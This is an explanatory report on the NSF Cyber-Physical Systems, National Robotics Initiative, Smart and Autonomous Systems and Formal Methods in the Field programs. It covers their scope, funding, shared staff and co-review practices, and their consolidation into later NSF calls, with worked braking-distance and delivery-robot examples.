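# The NSF Cyber-Physical Systems program and its sister programs in robotics, autonomy and formal methods

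## What are the four NSF programs, and which of them still exist?

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities outside medicine. Between 2008 and 2018 it opened four grant programs related to machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world: Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS), the National Robotics Initiative (NRI), Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS) and Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF). As of December 2026, only CPS still accepts proposals, under a longer name and as part of a much larger call. NSF has archived the other three, but their documents remain online.

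### How NSF pays for research

NSF consists of directorates, each responsible for a broad area of science, and each directorate consists of divisions. Two directorates are relevant to these programs. The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) has had divisions for Computer and Network Systems (CNS), Computing and Communication Foundations (CCF) and Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS). The relevant divisions in the Directorate for Engineering (ENG) are Civil, Mechanical and Manufacturing Innovation (CMMI) and Electrical, Communications and Cyber Systems (ECCS).

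An NSF program has a topic, a budget and a staff. It begins with a solicitation, a published call for proposals that sets the scope, grant sizes and rules. A university submits a proposal on behalf of the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who will lead the project. An NSF program officer checks that the proposal fits the call and sends it to a panel of outside researchers, who judge it on intellectual merit and on "broader impacts", meaning its benefit to society. The panel only advises the program officer, who recommends which proposals to fund. NSF then makes the awards, mostly grants of three to five years.

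Two programs can review one proposal together (co-review), and two programs or agencies can split the cost of one award (co-funding). Other federal agencies can join a solicitation as partners and pick proposals that serve their own missions.

### Cyber-physical systems, hybrid systems and formal methods

A car with automatic emergency braking is a cyber-physical system. A radar measures the distance to an obstacle, software determines whether to brake, and the brakes slow the car, which changes the next radar reading. Explaining what the car will do requires both the program code and the mechanics. The first CPS solicitation, NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 08-611), defined the term as "the tight conjoining of and coordination between computational and physical resources". The current program page, NSF's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*, adds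 that the computational and physical parts depend on each other, and that this dependence often includes the people who use the system.

A hybrid system is the mathematical model that suits such a machine. The braking software is in one of two modes, "drive" or "brake", and jumps between them in a single step. Within each mode, the speed and the distance change continuously, according to differential equations. Suppose the obstacle is stationary, the car approaches at speed *v*, the system needs a time *t* to react, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate *a*. The car stops in time if the distance to the obstacle is greater than *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, that comes to 4 + 25 = 29 metres, so the software must jump to "brake" before the car is that close.

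Formal methods use logic and mathematics to specify, build and check systems. Engineers could use them to prove that the car's distance never reaches zero for any starting speed and distance that satisfy the inequality, whereas test drives cover only the cases that somebody drives. The proof applies to the model, which assumes that the brakes can deliver 8 metres per second squared. They cannot do so on ice, so the guarantee does not hold there.

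### The four programs

**CPS** is the oldest of the four programs. CISE and ENG founded it jointly, with a first proposal deadline of February 27, 2009. According to the 2008 solicitation, they worked together because computer science rests on discrete mathematics and engineering mostly on continuous mathematics. Designers therefore built the computing and physical parts of a system with separate methods, then had to test the whole system at length. NSF estimated that certifying such systems accounted for more than half of their total cost. It wanted principles that would apply to cars, power grids and medical devices alike, and discouraged solutions for a single application.

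NSF's last stand-alone call for the program was *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 24-581). By then three CISE divisions (CNS, CCF and IIS) and two in ENG (CMMI and ECCS) shared the program. The partners were the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate, the Federal Highway Administration and the Department of Agriculture's research-funding arm, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had just left. Grants ranged from "Small" projects of up to $600,000 to "Frontier" projects of up to $7 million.

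**NRI** started in 2011 with NSF 11-553. It focused on co-robots, NSF's word for robots that work beside or with people. The revised call, *National Robotics Initiative (NRI)* (NSF 12-607), explains that older industrial robots were large, fast and dangerous, and that their designers assumed they would be completely isolated from people. The newer markets were for machines that share a space with people. CISE and ENG ran the program jointly, with NASA, NIH and the Department of Agriculture as partners.

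The first five years dealt mainly with one robot helping one person. The second phase, *National Robotics Initiative 2.0* (NSF 17-518), moved on to teams of several robots and several people, and to robots that users could adapt to many tasks. The Departments of Energy and Defense were now sponsors alongside the Department of Agriculture, NIH had withdrawn, and NASA did not take part in fiscal year 2017. NRI-3.0 (NSF 21-559) was the final version.

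**S&AS** had its home in one CISE division, IIS, and issued two solicitations, NSF 16-608 and NSF 18-557. The last deadline they list fell in June 2020. The program's subject was the "intelligent physical system", a machine that perceives, reasons and acts for long periods with little or no human supervision, such as a self-driving vehicle or an underwater explorer. In NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, the program's page, the complaint about existing systems is that they mostly follow pre-programmed routines and cannot tell when a situation lies outside their competence. NSF asked for research on four qualities:

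- cognizant: the system knows its own limits, anticipates failures and plans again
- taskable: it can turn a vague instruction into concrete actions
- adaptive: it learns from its own experience and from others
- ethical: it takes social and legal rules into account when it decides

**FMitF** ran from NSF 18-536 to NSF 24-509. The same three CISE divisions sponsored it, and the final call had no sponsor outside NSF. Its scope went beyond physical machines. It paired formal methods specialists with researchers in a "field" of computing that could use those methods, because NSF thought the two groups worked largely apart. A main research proposal needed at least one investigator from each group and had to advance both subjects. Smaller grants helped turn research tools into usable ones. At first NSF limited the field to five areas, including computer networks and machine learning. By 2022,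 NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* (NSF 22-618) also accepted proposals from other fields within CISE's remit. The last call, NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* (NSF 24-509), added a track for teaching materials and raised the maximum research award from $750,000 to $1 million.

The table shows how much NSF expected to spend when it published each call and, where available, how many awards it expected to make.

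| Program | Solicitation or fiscal year | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| CPS | NSF 08-611, first competition | $30M, 30–40 awards |
| CPS | FY 2016 | $34.0M |
| CPS | FY 2017 | $31.5M |
| CPS | FY 2024 (NSF 24-581) | $30.07M, 20–31 awards |
| NRI | NSF 12-607 | $40–50M a year, 25–40 awards |
| NRI-2.0 | NSF 17-518 | $30–45M a year, 40–70 awards |
| S&AS | NSF 16-608 | $16.5M |
| S&AS | NSF 18-557 | $12M |
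| FMitF | NSF 18-596 | $10M |
| FMitF | NSF 24-509 | $10.5M, 18 awards |

The table's figures are planned amounts, which every solicitation makes subject to the availability of funds, and actual spending could differ a good deal. *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*, a set of slides for applicants by Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, puts the CPS total at about $856 million across 1,424 awards from 2009 to 2025. That averages about $50 million a year, well above any CPS figure in the table. Early-career grants, which CPS began to accept in 2013, and money from partner agencies may explain part of the gap.

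### CPS after the 2025 merger

On July 25, 2025, NSF posted *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), a single call for most of CISE's standing research programs. The call, NSF 25-543, is known as Future Computing Research, or "Future CoRe". It replaced the solicitations for CPS and for Smart and Connected Communities (S&CC), a program for technology that towns and other communities develop with researchers. The two merged into one of Future CoRe's eleven programs, Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities, which keeps the abbreviation CPS. Dubey and colleagues present the merger as a sign that the area has matured.

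The merged program has two tracks. CPS-FR, for foundational research, directly continues the old program. NSF lists its topics as AI-enabled autonomy, safe learning, control, and formal methods for verifying systems that include AI. CPS-CIR, for community-inspired research, continues the work of S&CC and expects applicants to shape their research questions with a clearly defined community. CISE administers both tracks. ENG, a joint founder, is now one of four collaborating directorates. The slides still list NIFA and the Federal Highway Administration as outside partners, but no longer list Homeland Security.

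Future CoRe limits each project to $1 million over four years, so the new call has no equivalent of the Frontier class, which allowed up to $7 million. An investigator may take part in at most two proposals in any twelve months across all eleven programs. Previously, the same person could submit two to CPS and three more to FMitF, one in each track. NSF plans to spend up to $280 million a year on 400 to 600 awards across Future CoRe, with no separate sum for CPS.

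### The end of FMitF

FMitF closed a few weeks before Future CoRe appeared. NSF's program page, *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, is marked "archived" but gives no date, reason or successor. The date comes from HigherGov's *Formal Methods in the Field*, a commercial copy of the federal grants listing, which shows that NSF last updated the entry on June 6, 2025 and set it to archive the next day.

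The solicitation listed a further deadline of February 17, 2026, but NSF archived the call eight months before then and almost certainly did not hold that round. The award record for *Specifying, Synthesizing, and Verifying Heterogeneous Coherence Protocols*, a project on the rules that keep processors' copies of shared memory consistent, suggests that NSF did fund proposals from the previous round. The $299,700 grant to the University of Texas at Austin started on September 15, 2025 and runs until August 2028.

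We can only infer why NSF closed the program. The timing fits the wider consolidation, but FMitF is not among the three solicitations that NSF 25-543 replaces. Formal methods research now fits most naturally in Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF), a Future CoRe program that includes the verification of computer hardware and software. Proofs about cars, robots or power grids fit CPS-FR. A proposal can name more than one Future CoRe program in its title, so the pairing that FMitF required is still possible, but NSF no longer reserves money for it.

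### Where robotics and autonomy went

Before NRI ended, NSF created Foundational Research in Robotics (FRR) as one of its core programs, in August 2020, according to *Robotics at NSF* (Wachs and Berg, 2023). NSF said it intended the program to "erase artificial disciplinary boundaries", and program officers from five CISE and ENG divisions managed it. NRI-3.0 came out after FRR began, so for a time roboticists could apply to both.

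FRR remains separate from Future CoRe and is open. NSF's *Foundational Research in Robotics (FRR)* refers applicants to the current guidelines, NSF 27-501, numbered for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The program's description now opens with reindustrialisation, competitiveness and security, whereas NRI's opened with robots that work beside people. One NRI partnership, between NSF and NIFA, continues in a new form. In NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* on agricultural robotics, the two agencies invite joint proposals through FRR.

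S&AS has no named successor. Long-term autonomy now falls under CPS-FR, FRR or the Future CoRe program called Robust Intelligence, which supports research on intelligent systems in complex, realistic settings. But none of the eleven program summaries in NSF 25-543 mentions the "ethical" strand of S&AS, which covered machines that weigh legal and social rules in their own decisions.

### Changes in 2026

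On August 17, 2026, NSF released twelve new funding calls worth over $1.5 billion. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) lists only one from CISE, Expeditions in Computing, which funds large, long-range projects, so the August calls left Future CoRe in place. The changes in ENG were greater. CMMI and ECCS, the two divisions that used to share CPS, both issued new calls, and the University of Kentucky's summary links these to NSF's reorganisation. CMMI now has a program for Intelligent and Interactive Dynamic Systems, and ECCS has one that covers control, learning and networks of cooperating machines. Both could fund work on autonomy that does not fit CPS. A third ENG division now runs a program called Chemical Process Systems, also abbreviated CPS, which applicants could confuse with the original.

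Stone (2026), NSF's acting head, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* on September 10 that the agency is merging and simplifying its funding opportunities and will experiment with how it reviews proposals. One experiment would let a single reviewer champion a proposal that the panel as a whole might reject.

Funding may matter more than structure in the short run. Granted's *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026) reports that CISE had made 474 new grants in the fiscal year by August 19, 2026, compared with an average of 838 by that point in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Granted is a commercial vendor, and its count covers the whole directorate, so it does not show how CPS itself has fared. But a drop of more than 40 percent would be hard for any one CISE program to escape. Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that NSF's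 standing in the executive branch has collapsed over twenty years, while the congressional appropriations committees have kept defending it. Under NSF 25-543, the next target date for CPS proposals is February 4, 2027.

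## How did NSF divide autonomy, robotics and formal methods among the programs?

### The workshops of autumn 2015

In September 2015, when CPS and the NRI were the only two of the four programs that existed, NSF held a workshop on how they fitted together. According to the summary, *National Science Foundation Workshop on Future Directions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), CPS researchers wanted formal guarantees about a system, its software and its interface with the physical world, while NRI researchers wanted to get robots working among people. The two communities shared some problems, such as proving how a machine with a complex specification will behave in an uncertain environment. Participants thought the differences in perspective suggested broad research opportunities beyond both programs.

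*Next Generation Robotics* (Christensen, Okamura and colleagues, 2016), a review of the first five years of the National Robotics Initiative (NRI), describes the workshop as dealing with CPS, the NRI and the need for more autonomous systems. It notes that self-driving cars had by then covered 1.5 million miles but depended on detailed maps and coped poorly with bad weather, and that many other robots worked only under tightly constrained conditions. The review called for better coordination among programs on physical interaction, perception and artificial intelligence.

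A month after the NSF workshop, the Department of Defense funded another at the University of Pennsylvania, on October 19 and 20. *Future Directions of Intelligent Physical Systems*, the workshop report by Koditschek, Kumar and Lee, defines the subject as the study of agents that perceive, reason and act on their physical environment, and that can work with human and other partners. One hypothetical example is a rescue machine that knows its own abilities, estimates how difficult the terrain is and weighs the odds of failure against the urgency of the mission. Some of the two dozen or so participants wanted mathematical foundations and algorithms for verification, while others argued "in defense of hacks", fearing that premature theory would stifle ideas.

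S&AS, which opened the next year, used the same term, "intelligent physical systems", and had a similar interest in machines that can assess their own limits. The shared wording does not show that NSF took the idea from the Pennsylvania workshop. Some of the same people took part in these efforts. Vijay Kumar helped edit both reports, and Reid Simmons, the first contact listed for S&AS, contributed to the review by Christensen and colleagues.

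### Autonomy in the CPS solicitations

Autonomy was part of CPS from the beginning. In the 2008 call, NSF listed it among the qualities that it expected future systems to have. It became a research focus in its own right in 2016, when NSF 16-549 introduced the heading "CPS Autonomy" with three questions:

- What basic research would allow autonomous systems to work dependably, safely and securely in changing and uncertain environments, with varying degrees of human involvement?
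- How far would the advances generalise and scale, and how "trustworthy" would they be?
- Which perspectives from other disciplines could contribute?

In NSF 17-529, NSF removed the year-old autonomy heading from the CPS solicitation, along with a similar focus on smart communities, because each topic now had its own solicitation. Applicants interested in autonomy could apply to Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS), although NSF said the subject was still of interest to CPS.

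NSF also rewrote the CPS questions on verification. In the 2016 version, it had asked, among other things, how to certify very large systems quickly. The new version concerned autonomous systems with people "in or on the loop", meaning people who take part in the machine's decisions or supervise them. NSF asked how to combine verification at design time with verification in real time, while the system operates.

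The braking car from the previous section shows why both matter. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the car needs 4 + 400/8 = 54 metres instead of 29 to stop from 20 metres per second. The design-time proof then no longer applies. A real-time monitor could estimate the available grip and make the car slow down or brake earlier. An autonomous car needs such a monitor more than an ordinary one does, because it has no driver to notice the rain.

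In 2017, NSF moved the general subject of autonomy to S&AS and kept the verification of autonomous machines in CPS. The next year's call for CPS, NSF 18-538, again listed autonomy as a core research area, alongside others such as control, privacy, safety and verification, but did not restore the three questions from 2016. S&AS still had three deadlines left, so for about two years researchers could submit autonomy proposals to either program.

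NSF gave no reason for the change, but machine learning was probably a factor. The 2018 call added questions about what verification means for autonomous systems that learn from experience, and about how to reconcile machine learning with formal methods. A proof about a controller applies to the version that engineers analysed, so it may no longer hold if the controller keeps learning and its behaviour changes. That problem involves both autonomy and verification, and it would probably have been hard for NSF to keep the two in separate programs.

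The later calls kept autonomy where it was. NSF described its revisions in *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Program Solicitation 19-553* (2019) as minimal. By then it had been funding Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS) for two years, yet the main text of the CPS call includes a new question on how autonomy and artificial intelligence would change system design and verification. The call also mentions the Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) program.

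By 2021 NSF had drawn a firmer boundary between CPS and robotics. NSF 21-551 excluded proposals that would improve a robot or a class of robots without contributing to cyber-physical systems beyond robotics. NSF referred such applicants to its robotics programs. The final stand-alone call, NSF 24-581, kept this exclusion and retained autonomy as a core area. A robot could still be the test case in a CPS proposal if the results would carry over to other kinds of system. In the same call, NSF also advised researchers who worked mainly on networks or computer systems to consider other CISE programs.

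### The scope of S&AS

NSF compared the programs in the first S&AS call, NSF 16-608, under the heading "Relationship to other NSF Programs". It said that S&AS, CPS and the NRI shared some application areas but differed in their research themes, goals, tools and approaches.

| Program | Type of system | Main research questions in NSF's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NRI | Co-robots | How can many robots work with many people, take on varied tasks with little modification, learn from large data sets and operate reliably? |
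| CPS | Engineered systems that integrate computation and physical components | How can engineers design, verify and control such systems in real time, and make them safe, secure and trustworthy? |
| S&AS | Intelligent physical systems | How can a machine know its limits, carry out vague instructions, learn from experience and follow social and legal rules? |

The second S&AS call, NSF 18-557, updated its description of the NRI to match NRI-2.0, adding more on natural communication and personalised interaction. It left the description of CPS unchanged. Its comparison of the programs omitted FMitF, although NSF had already published the first FMitF call.

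NSF illustrated each S&AS theme with an example machine. A "cognizant" car would detect when the weather or its own condition ruled out self-driving. A "taskable" robot assistant would infer a complex task from simple, incomplete spoken instructions. An "adaptive" sensor network would rearrange itself to suit its location. An "ethical" drone would balance surveillance against privacy and turn off its camera when it pointed inside a home.

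The themes shifted slightly between the two calls. The adaptive theme was originally called "reflective" and included a machine's ability to monitor its own actions and diagnose problems. In 2018 NSF moved those abilities to the cognizant theme. The first call had a fifth theme, "knowledge-rich", for systems that combine several kinds of reasoning, such as probability and common sense. In the second call, NSF treated this as something all intelligent physical systems needed.

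Of the four themes, the cognizant theme is most directly connected to trustworthy autonomy, because a machine that can tell when it is outside its competence can stop or ask for help before it causes harm. The taskable theme included a measurable degree of confidence that the machine would do what its user meant. The ethical theme was much harder to define. NSF wanted machines to reject commands that violated moral imperatives and to "correctly apply ethical decision making" when imperatives conflicted, but it offered no test of correctness as clear as the one for the braking car, whose distance to the obstacle must never reach zero.

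S&AS also relied more on experiments than on proofs. Its larger "integrative" projects had to evaluate physical systems, preferably in real-world settings. From 2018 NSF expected formal hypotheses, controlled experiments and statistical analysis. CPS required prototypes or testbeds for its larger projects too, but NSF also stated in the CPS calls that certain systems would need provable behaviour.

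Every S&AS proposal had to show its relevance to a specific physical system, which ruled out research relevant only to software agents without a body. A planning algorithm could qualify if it was for an underwater vehicle, but not if it was for a trading program. In the second call, NSF also excluded pre-programmed factory robots, as well as sensor networks that could not rearrange themselves or adapt to unexpected changes. These systems may run for months without supervision, but NSF took autonomy to mean coping with situations that nobody had anticipated.

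### The "field" in FMitF

FMitF was for formal methods in areas where they were not yet established. Its first call, NSF 18-536, defined the "field" as parts of computing without established communities of researchers developing and applying formal methods. It named cyber-physical systems, robotics, and hardware and software development as areas where formal methods had already succeeded. NSF returned proposals on unlisted fields without review.

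The list of fields changed several times:

| Solicitation | Fields open to research proposals |
|---|---|
| NSF 18-536 (2018) | Computer networks, cyber-human systems, machine learning, operating and distributed systems |
| NSF 18-596 (2018) | The same four, plus hybrid/dynamical systems |
| NSF 19-613 (2019) | Embedded systems in place of hybrid/dynamical systems |
| NSF 20-613 (2020) | Cyber-human systems under a new name, human-centred computing |
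| NSF 22-618 (2022) | Any area of computing without an established formal methods community, with the previous five as priorities |

NSF's statement in 2022 that the program began with five fields therefore overlooks the very first call, which had four.

Hybrid systems were an odd addition to FMitF, since NSF's S&AS calls described verifying them as a goal of CPS. The argument for including them was that they need techniques that combine discrete and continuous mathematics, which is similar to the original argument for CPS in 2008.

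NSF did not explain why it replaced hybrid systems with embedded systems a year later. One possible reason is that hybrid systems already had a formal methods community, and so did not meet the program's definition of a field. The change may have had little practical effect, because the description of embedded systems still covered software that must meet requirements in a continuous physical environment, often in real time. The new description emphasized networks and malicious attacks more, and no longer mentioned classical control problems such as the automatic construction of controllers.

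Under the 2022 expansion, applicants who proposed an unlisted field had to make a strong case that it did not yet benefit from formal methods. That case would have been awkward to make for robotics, because the same call still cited robotics and cyber-physical systems as successes.

NSF required both the formal methods expert and the field expert on a research proposal to be lead or co-lead investigators. A collaboration plan had to show that their skills were complementary and describe how they would work together. NSF reasoned that many practical systems lacked basic guarantees, while many formal methods relied on assumptions that didn't hold for any realistic system. It cited the computer scientist Robin Milner, who argued in 1986 that design must be grounded in theory and that the important theoretical concepts come from long exposure to applications.

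NSF required the same balance in a project's content, and excluded both proposals that merely applied existing formal methods and theoretical advances not motivated by a realistic problem. From the second call onwards, a project could treat security as part of general correctness but could not focus on defending against particular attacks. The program's smaller grants did not require the pair of experts.

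FMitF was one of several NSF programs that funded formal methods. *Formal Methods at the National Science Foundation* (Amla, 2019), a presentation by one of the agency's program directors, lists six, including FMitF, CPS, Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF) and a cybersecurity program, but not the NRI or S&AS. The list suggests where NSF expected to find formal methods work, though robotics grants may also have paid for some verification. The presentation also sorts sample awards by topic, and one of the three under "Cyber Physical Systems" is an FMitF award for predicting whether highly automated cars on a highway will remain safe.

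### One delivery robot, four proposals

A research team with a wheeled delivery robot could use it in a proposal to any of the four programs. Suppose the robot carries parcels along city pavements, and a neural network trained on camera images detects pedestrians and estimates their distance. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. By the formula for the braking car, it needs 0.3 + 1.125 metres, or about 1.43 metres, to stop for a pedestrian standing still.

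The CPS proposal would cover the whole loop from camera to wheels. If the network's distance estimate is never wrong by more than *e*, the robot is safe as long as it starts braking when the estimated distance falls to *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*. If *e* is half a metre, that is about 1.93 metres. Justifying *e* is difficult because engineers cannot read it directly from the network, and if the network misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no estimate to correct. The team might establish a limit on the error under stated conditions, such as daylight and dry weather, and build a monitor that slows the robot when those conditions no longer hold. Under the 2021 and 2024 calls, the team would also need to show that the method could help with systems other than robots, such as power grids or medical devices.

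An **NRI-2.0** project would focus mainly on the people around the robot. The team might study how a dozen robots and the staff who load them should divide up the deliveries, or how a robot can signal to a pedestrian that it will give way. It could also study whether a shop owner could adapt the robot to another job without redesigning it. The project would use the vision network as a component and would not have to prove anything about it.

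Under S&AS, the team might plan to leave the robot on its own for a winter. The robot would have to detect that snow had made its camera unreliable, then choose another route or ask for help. It would also have to interpret instructions like "leave it somewhere dry" and avoid waiting on a wheelchair ramp, even if that was the most convenient spot. For an integrative grant, the researchers would run the robot on real streets to test hypotheses they had stated in advance.

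**FMitF.** A formal methods researcher and a machine learning researcher would study the network itself, and might not need the wheels. They could try to prove that the network is locally robust. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's answer for an image *x*. The network is robust at *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ that differs from *x* by no more than a small amount ε. The pair might advance both subjects by developing a faster verification algorithm and a way to train networks that are easier to verify. Their proof would cover slight changes to known images, such as camera noise, but not a pedestrian who looked unlike anyone in those images. They would apply under machine learning, which was on every version of the list. If they had named robotics as their field before 2022, NSF would have returned the proposal.

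### Where the boundaries blur

The monitor that slows the robot would fit equally well in CPS, as real-time verification, and in S&AS, as a machine's awareness of its own limits. A method for justifying *e* could go to CPS or, with the right pair of investigators, to FMitF. A robot that shows pedestrians what it is about to do would fit the NRI's focus on natural communication, and also S&AS, which called for machines that people could understand and predict. NSF did not accept duplicate proposals, so the team would have to decide which contribution to emphasise.

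The programs overlapped less on ethics. The NRI supported research into the long-term social and economic effects of co-robots, and FMitF welcomed proofs that machine learning systems were fair. Machines that weigh moral and legal rules in their own decisions were a main theme only in S&AS. S&AS excluded software agents, whereas FMitF's first call gave recommender systems and intelligent tutors as examples of agents that formal techniques might make more trustworthy.

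## Did the programs share program officers and review proposals together?

NSF named several program officers as contacts for two of the four programs, so the programs shared some staff. NSF's general rules allow programs to review proposals jointly, but there is no clear public evidence that these programs did so routinely with each other.

### Shared program officers

Each solicitation lists program officers whom applicants can contact. The table shows every officer listed for more than one program in seven solicitations issued between 2016 and 2024, with the numbers of the solicitations that name them.

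| Officer and division | CPS | NRI-2.0 | S&AS | FMitF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Corman, CNS | 17-529, 24-581 | – | 16-608 | – |
| Radhakisan Baheti, ECCS | 17-529 | 17-518 | – | – |
| Bruce Kramer, CMMI | 17-529, 24-581 | 17-518 | – | – |
| Wendy Nilsen, IIS | 17-529 | 17-518 | – | – |
| Jie Yang, IIS | – | 17-518 | 16-608, 18-557 | – |
| Samee Khan, CNS | – | – | 16-608 | 18-596 |
| James Donlon, IIS | – | – | 18-557 | 18-596 |
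| Pavithra Prabhakar, CCF | 24-581 | – | – | 24-509 |

The three calls for fiscal year 2017 list 19 NSF officers. Five of them appear in two calls, and none appears in all three. CPS and the NRI had the most staff in common, with three officers on both the CPS list of ten and the NRI-2.0 list of nine. Corman was the first contact for CPS and the second for S&AS when NSF moved the general subject of autonomy from one program to the other.

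That link had ended by the 2018 call. NSF started S&AS under three computing divisions, IIS, CNS and CCF, but by then only IIS ran it. The call no longer listed Corman, Khan or Jack Snoeyink, who had been the only CCF officer. Corman was still at NSF, and was a CPS contact in 2024. In its revision notes, NSF explained the changes to the deadline, budgets and research focus, but not why only IIS remained. CNS and CCF may have stopped contributing money, which would fit the cut in the program's planned funding.

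FMitF had fewer links to the other programs. Donlon is the only person listed in both the FMitF and S&AS calls from 2018, because Khan had left the S&AS list before appearing in the second FMitF call. Prabhakar was the first of eight FMitF contacts in NSF 24-509 and, a few months later, one of 12 contacts for CPS. No one else appears in both calls. None of the NRI-2.0 contacts appears in either FMitF call.

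A shared officer knew the rules of both programs, could steer applicants to the more suitable one and had a good chance of noticing similar proposals. But the contact lists do not show who ran the panels or controlled the money, and NSF warned that the names were current only at the time of publication. Programs could also coordinate without a shared officer. Reid Simmons, the first contact listed for S&AS, is not named in the NRI-2.0 call, but he worked in the same division as four of its nine contacts.

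### How co-review works

Suppose the team with the delivery robot wants both CPS and FMitF to consider its proposal. NSF's Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide (PAPPG) sets out the general procedure, and NSF's advice page *Learn About Interdisciplinary Research* explains where co-review fits into it.

1. The team submits one proposal under one solicitation, in this case CPS. Sometimes it can also name other programs that it considers suitable to co-review the proposal.
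2. NSF decides which program will evaluate the proposal. A program officer can bring in a second program even if the team named only one.
3. The officers choose outside reviewers, usually three to ten, who write individual reviews, meet as a panel or do both. Co-review need not involve a shared panel. The officers could add formal methods experts to a CPS panel, or send the proposal to one panel from each program.
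4. The program officer recommends an award or a rejection to the division director, who normally gives the final approval on the scientific side.
5. A grants officer checks the finances and commits the money, generally within 30 days. Until then, nothing that a program officer tells the team obliges NSF to pay.

The PAPPG's chapter on review contains no formula for splitting the cost of an award between programs, so the officers presumably negotiate each split. For example, CPS might pay two thirds of the robot grant and FMitF one third.

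Outsiders would find it hard to check such a split. When an award draws on two "assistance listings", the government's catalogue numbers for grant funds, NSF refers grant holders to the federal database USAspending for the breakdown. But in the calls for these programs, each number covers a whole directorate. CPS used one number for computing and another for engineering, while S&AS and FMitF used only the computing number. Outsiders could therefore use the listings to separate engineering money from computing money in a CPS grant, but not to separate CPS money from FMitF money within the computing directorate.

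### How common co-review was

Across NSF, co-funding is fairly common, but few proposals go to more than one panel. NSF's *Report to the National Science Board* (2017) counts 1,051 research awards in fiscal year 2016 that received money from more than one division, about 12 percent of all research awards. For 383 of these, the divisions all belonged to the same directorate. Among research proposals that went to panels, 1.6 percent went to more than one, down from 2.7 percent ten years earlier. Most co-funded awards therefore cannot have gone to more than one panel.

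These figures do not show which programs were involved. They also leave out co-funding between two programs in the same division. For example, a grant split between CPS and FMitF would not be counted if both shares came from CCF.

NSF says on its advice page that co-reviewed proposals usually have a slightly better chance of funding than others. For the narrower category of proposals that went to multiple panels, the success rate used to be 4 to 6 percentage points higher than for proposals that went to one panel, but in 2016 it was 2 points lower. Either difference could reflect which proposals the program officers chose to share.

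On an archived page, NSF describes co-review as a frequent practice among core programs, the standing programs that cover a discipline. The four programs were special competitions with their own rules and dates, which probably made co-review harder. A CPS team with no formal methods specialist, for example, could not have met FMitF's requirement for a pair of experts. In fiscal year 2017 the deadlines for S&AS, NRI-2.0 and CPS fell within eleven weeks of one another, close enough for officers to compare proposals. The next year NSF moved the S&AS deadline to July, while the NRI-2.0 call had set its later deadlines for January. NSF acknowledges that co-review can take longer when programs have different schedules.

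NSF addressed the relationship between the programs most directly in the two S&AS calls, where it urged applicants to read the CPS and NRI solicitations and decide which program fitted best. It did not offer joint review in that passage. NSF also kept reviews separate when it created its core robotics program in 2020. Its announcement letter said the new program would not affect the review or funding of that year's NRI-2.0 proposals, although the same two directorates ran both.

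Some of the programs may still have reviewed or funded individual proposals together. NSF's award database lists the programs that pay for each grant, and groups of outside experts, called committees of visitors, periodically report on how NSF's programs have handled their proposals. Establishing how often any two of the four programs shared a proposal or a grant would require a systematic search of the database and these reports.

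### Duplicate proposals and limits on applicants

A team could not get two reviews by sending the same proposal to two programs. All four programs barred proposals that duplicated, or were "substantially similar" to, one that NSF was already considering. For CPS and NRI-2.0, NSF extended the rule to proposals that its partner agencies were considering. Under the CPS, NRI-2.0 and S&AS calls, NSF would return such proposals without review. NSF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* is slightly less strict. A team can ask for approval in advance, and NSF "may" return the extra copy if the team doesn't have it.

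In those three programs, NSF also returned any proposal it had previously rejected, unless the team had revised it to address the reviewers' concerns. The delivery-robot team could therefore try S&AS first and, if NSF rejected the proposal, revise it for CPS. For fiscal year 2017, S&AS closed on December 19, 2016, and the CPS window closed less than three months later, on March 6, 2017. NSF aimed to decide on at least three quarters of proposals within six months, so the team would probably have had to wait for the following year's CPS competition.

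NSF limited how many proposals one person could join, but counted each program separately. In fiscal year 2017 the limit was two proposals each for CPS, S&AS and NRI-2.0, and it applied to senior staff as well as lead investigators. One researcher could therefore join up to six proposals across the three programs, as long as they were sufficiently different. When someone exceeded a program's limit, NSF kept the first two proposals it had received and returned the rest. FMitF's second call in 2018 allowed each person one proposal in each of its two tracks.

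Separate proposal limits gave a productive group a reason to divide its work among the programs. The group could submit its verification method to CPS and its work on robots that ask for help to S&AS, and different reviewers would evaluate each proposal. Future CoRe gives groups much less opportunity to do this because a single limit covers all its programs.

### The NRI's interagency review

The NRI had joint review from the beginning, but between directorates and agencies rather than between programs. Farnam Jahanian, then head of NSF's computing directorate, wrote in the launch letter that his directorate would lead the program and manage merit review jointly with the directorates for engineering, education and the social sciences (Computing Community Consortium, 2011).

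Under NRI-2.0, every proposal went through the same NSF review, whichever agency might fund it. NSF and the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and Defense then chose which of the successful proposals to fund. Applicants could request a particular agency only if one of its program officers had agreed beforehand. The agency that made the award applied its own rules and could ask for a revised proposal.

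The agencies' budget limits affected which projects they could fund. A project at NRI-2.0's maximum of $1.5 million over four years would cost $375,000 a year. That was within the $400,000 annual limit at the Departments of Energy and Defense, although both expected most awards to be much smaller. It was above the $300,000 annual limit at the Agriculture Department's funding arm, NIFA, which also required prior approval for any project over $1.2 million.

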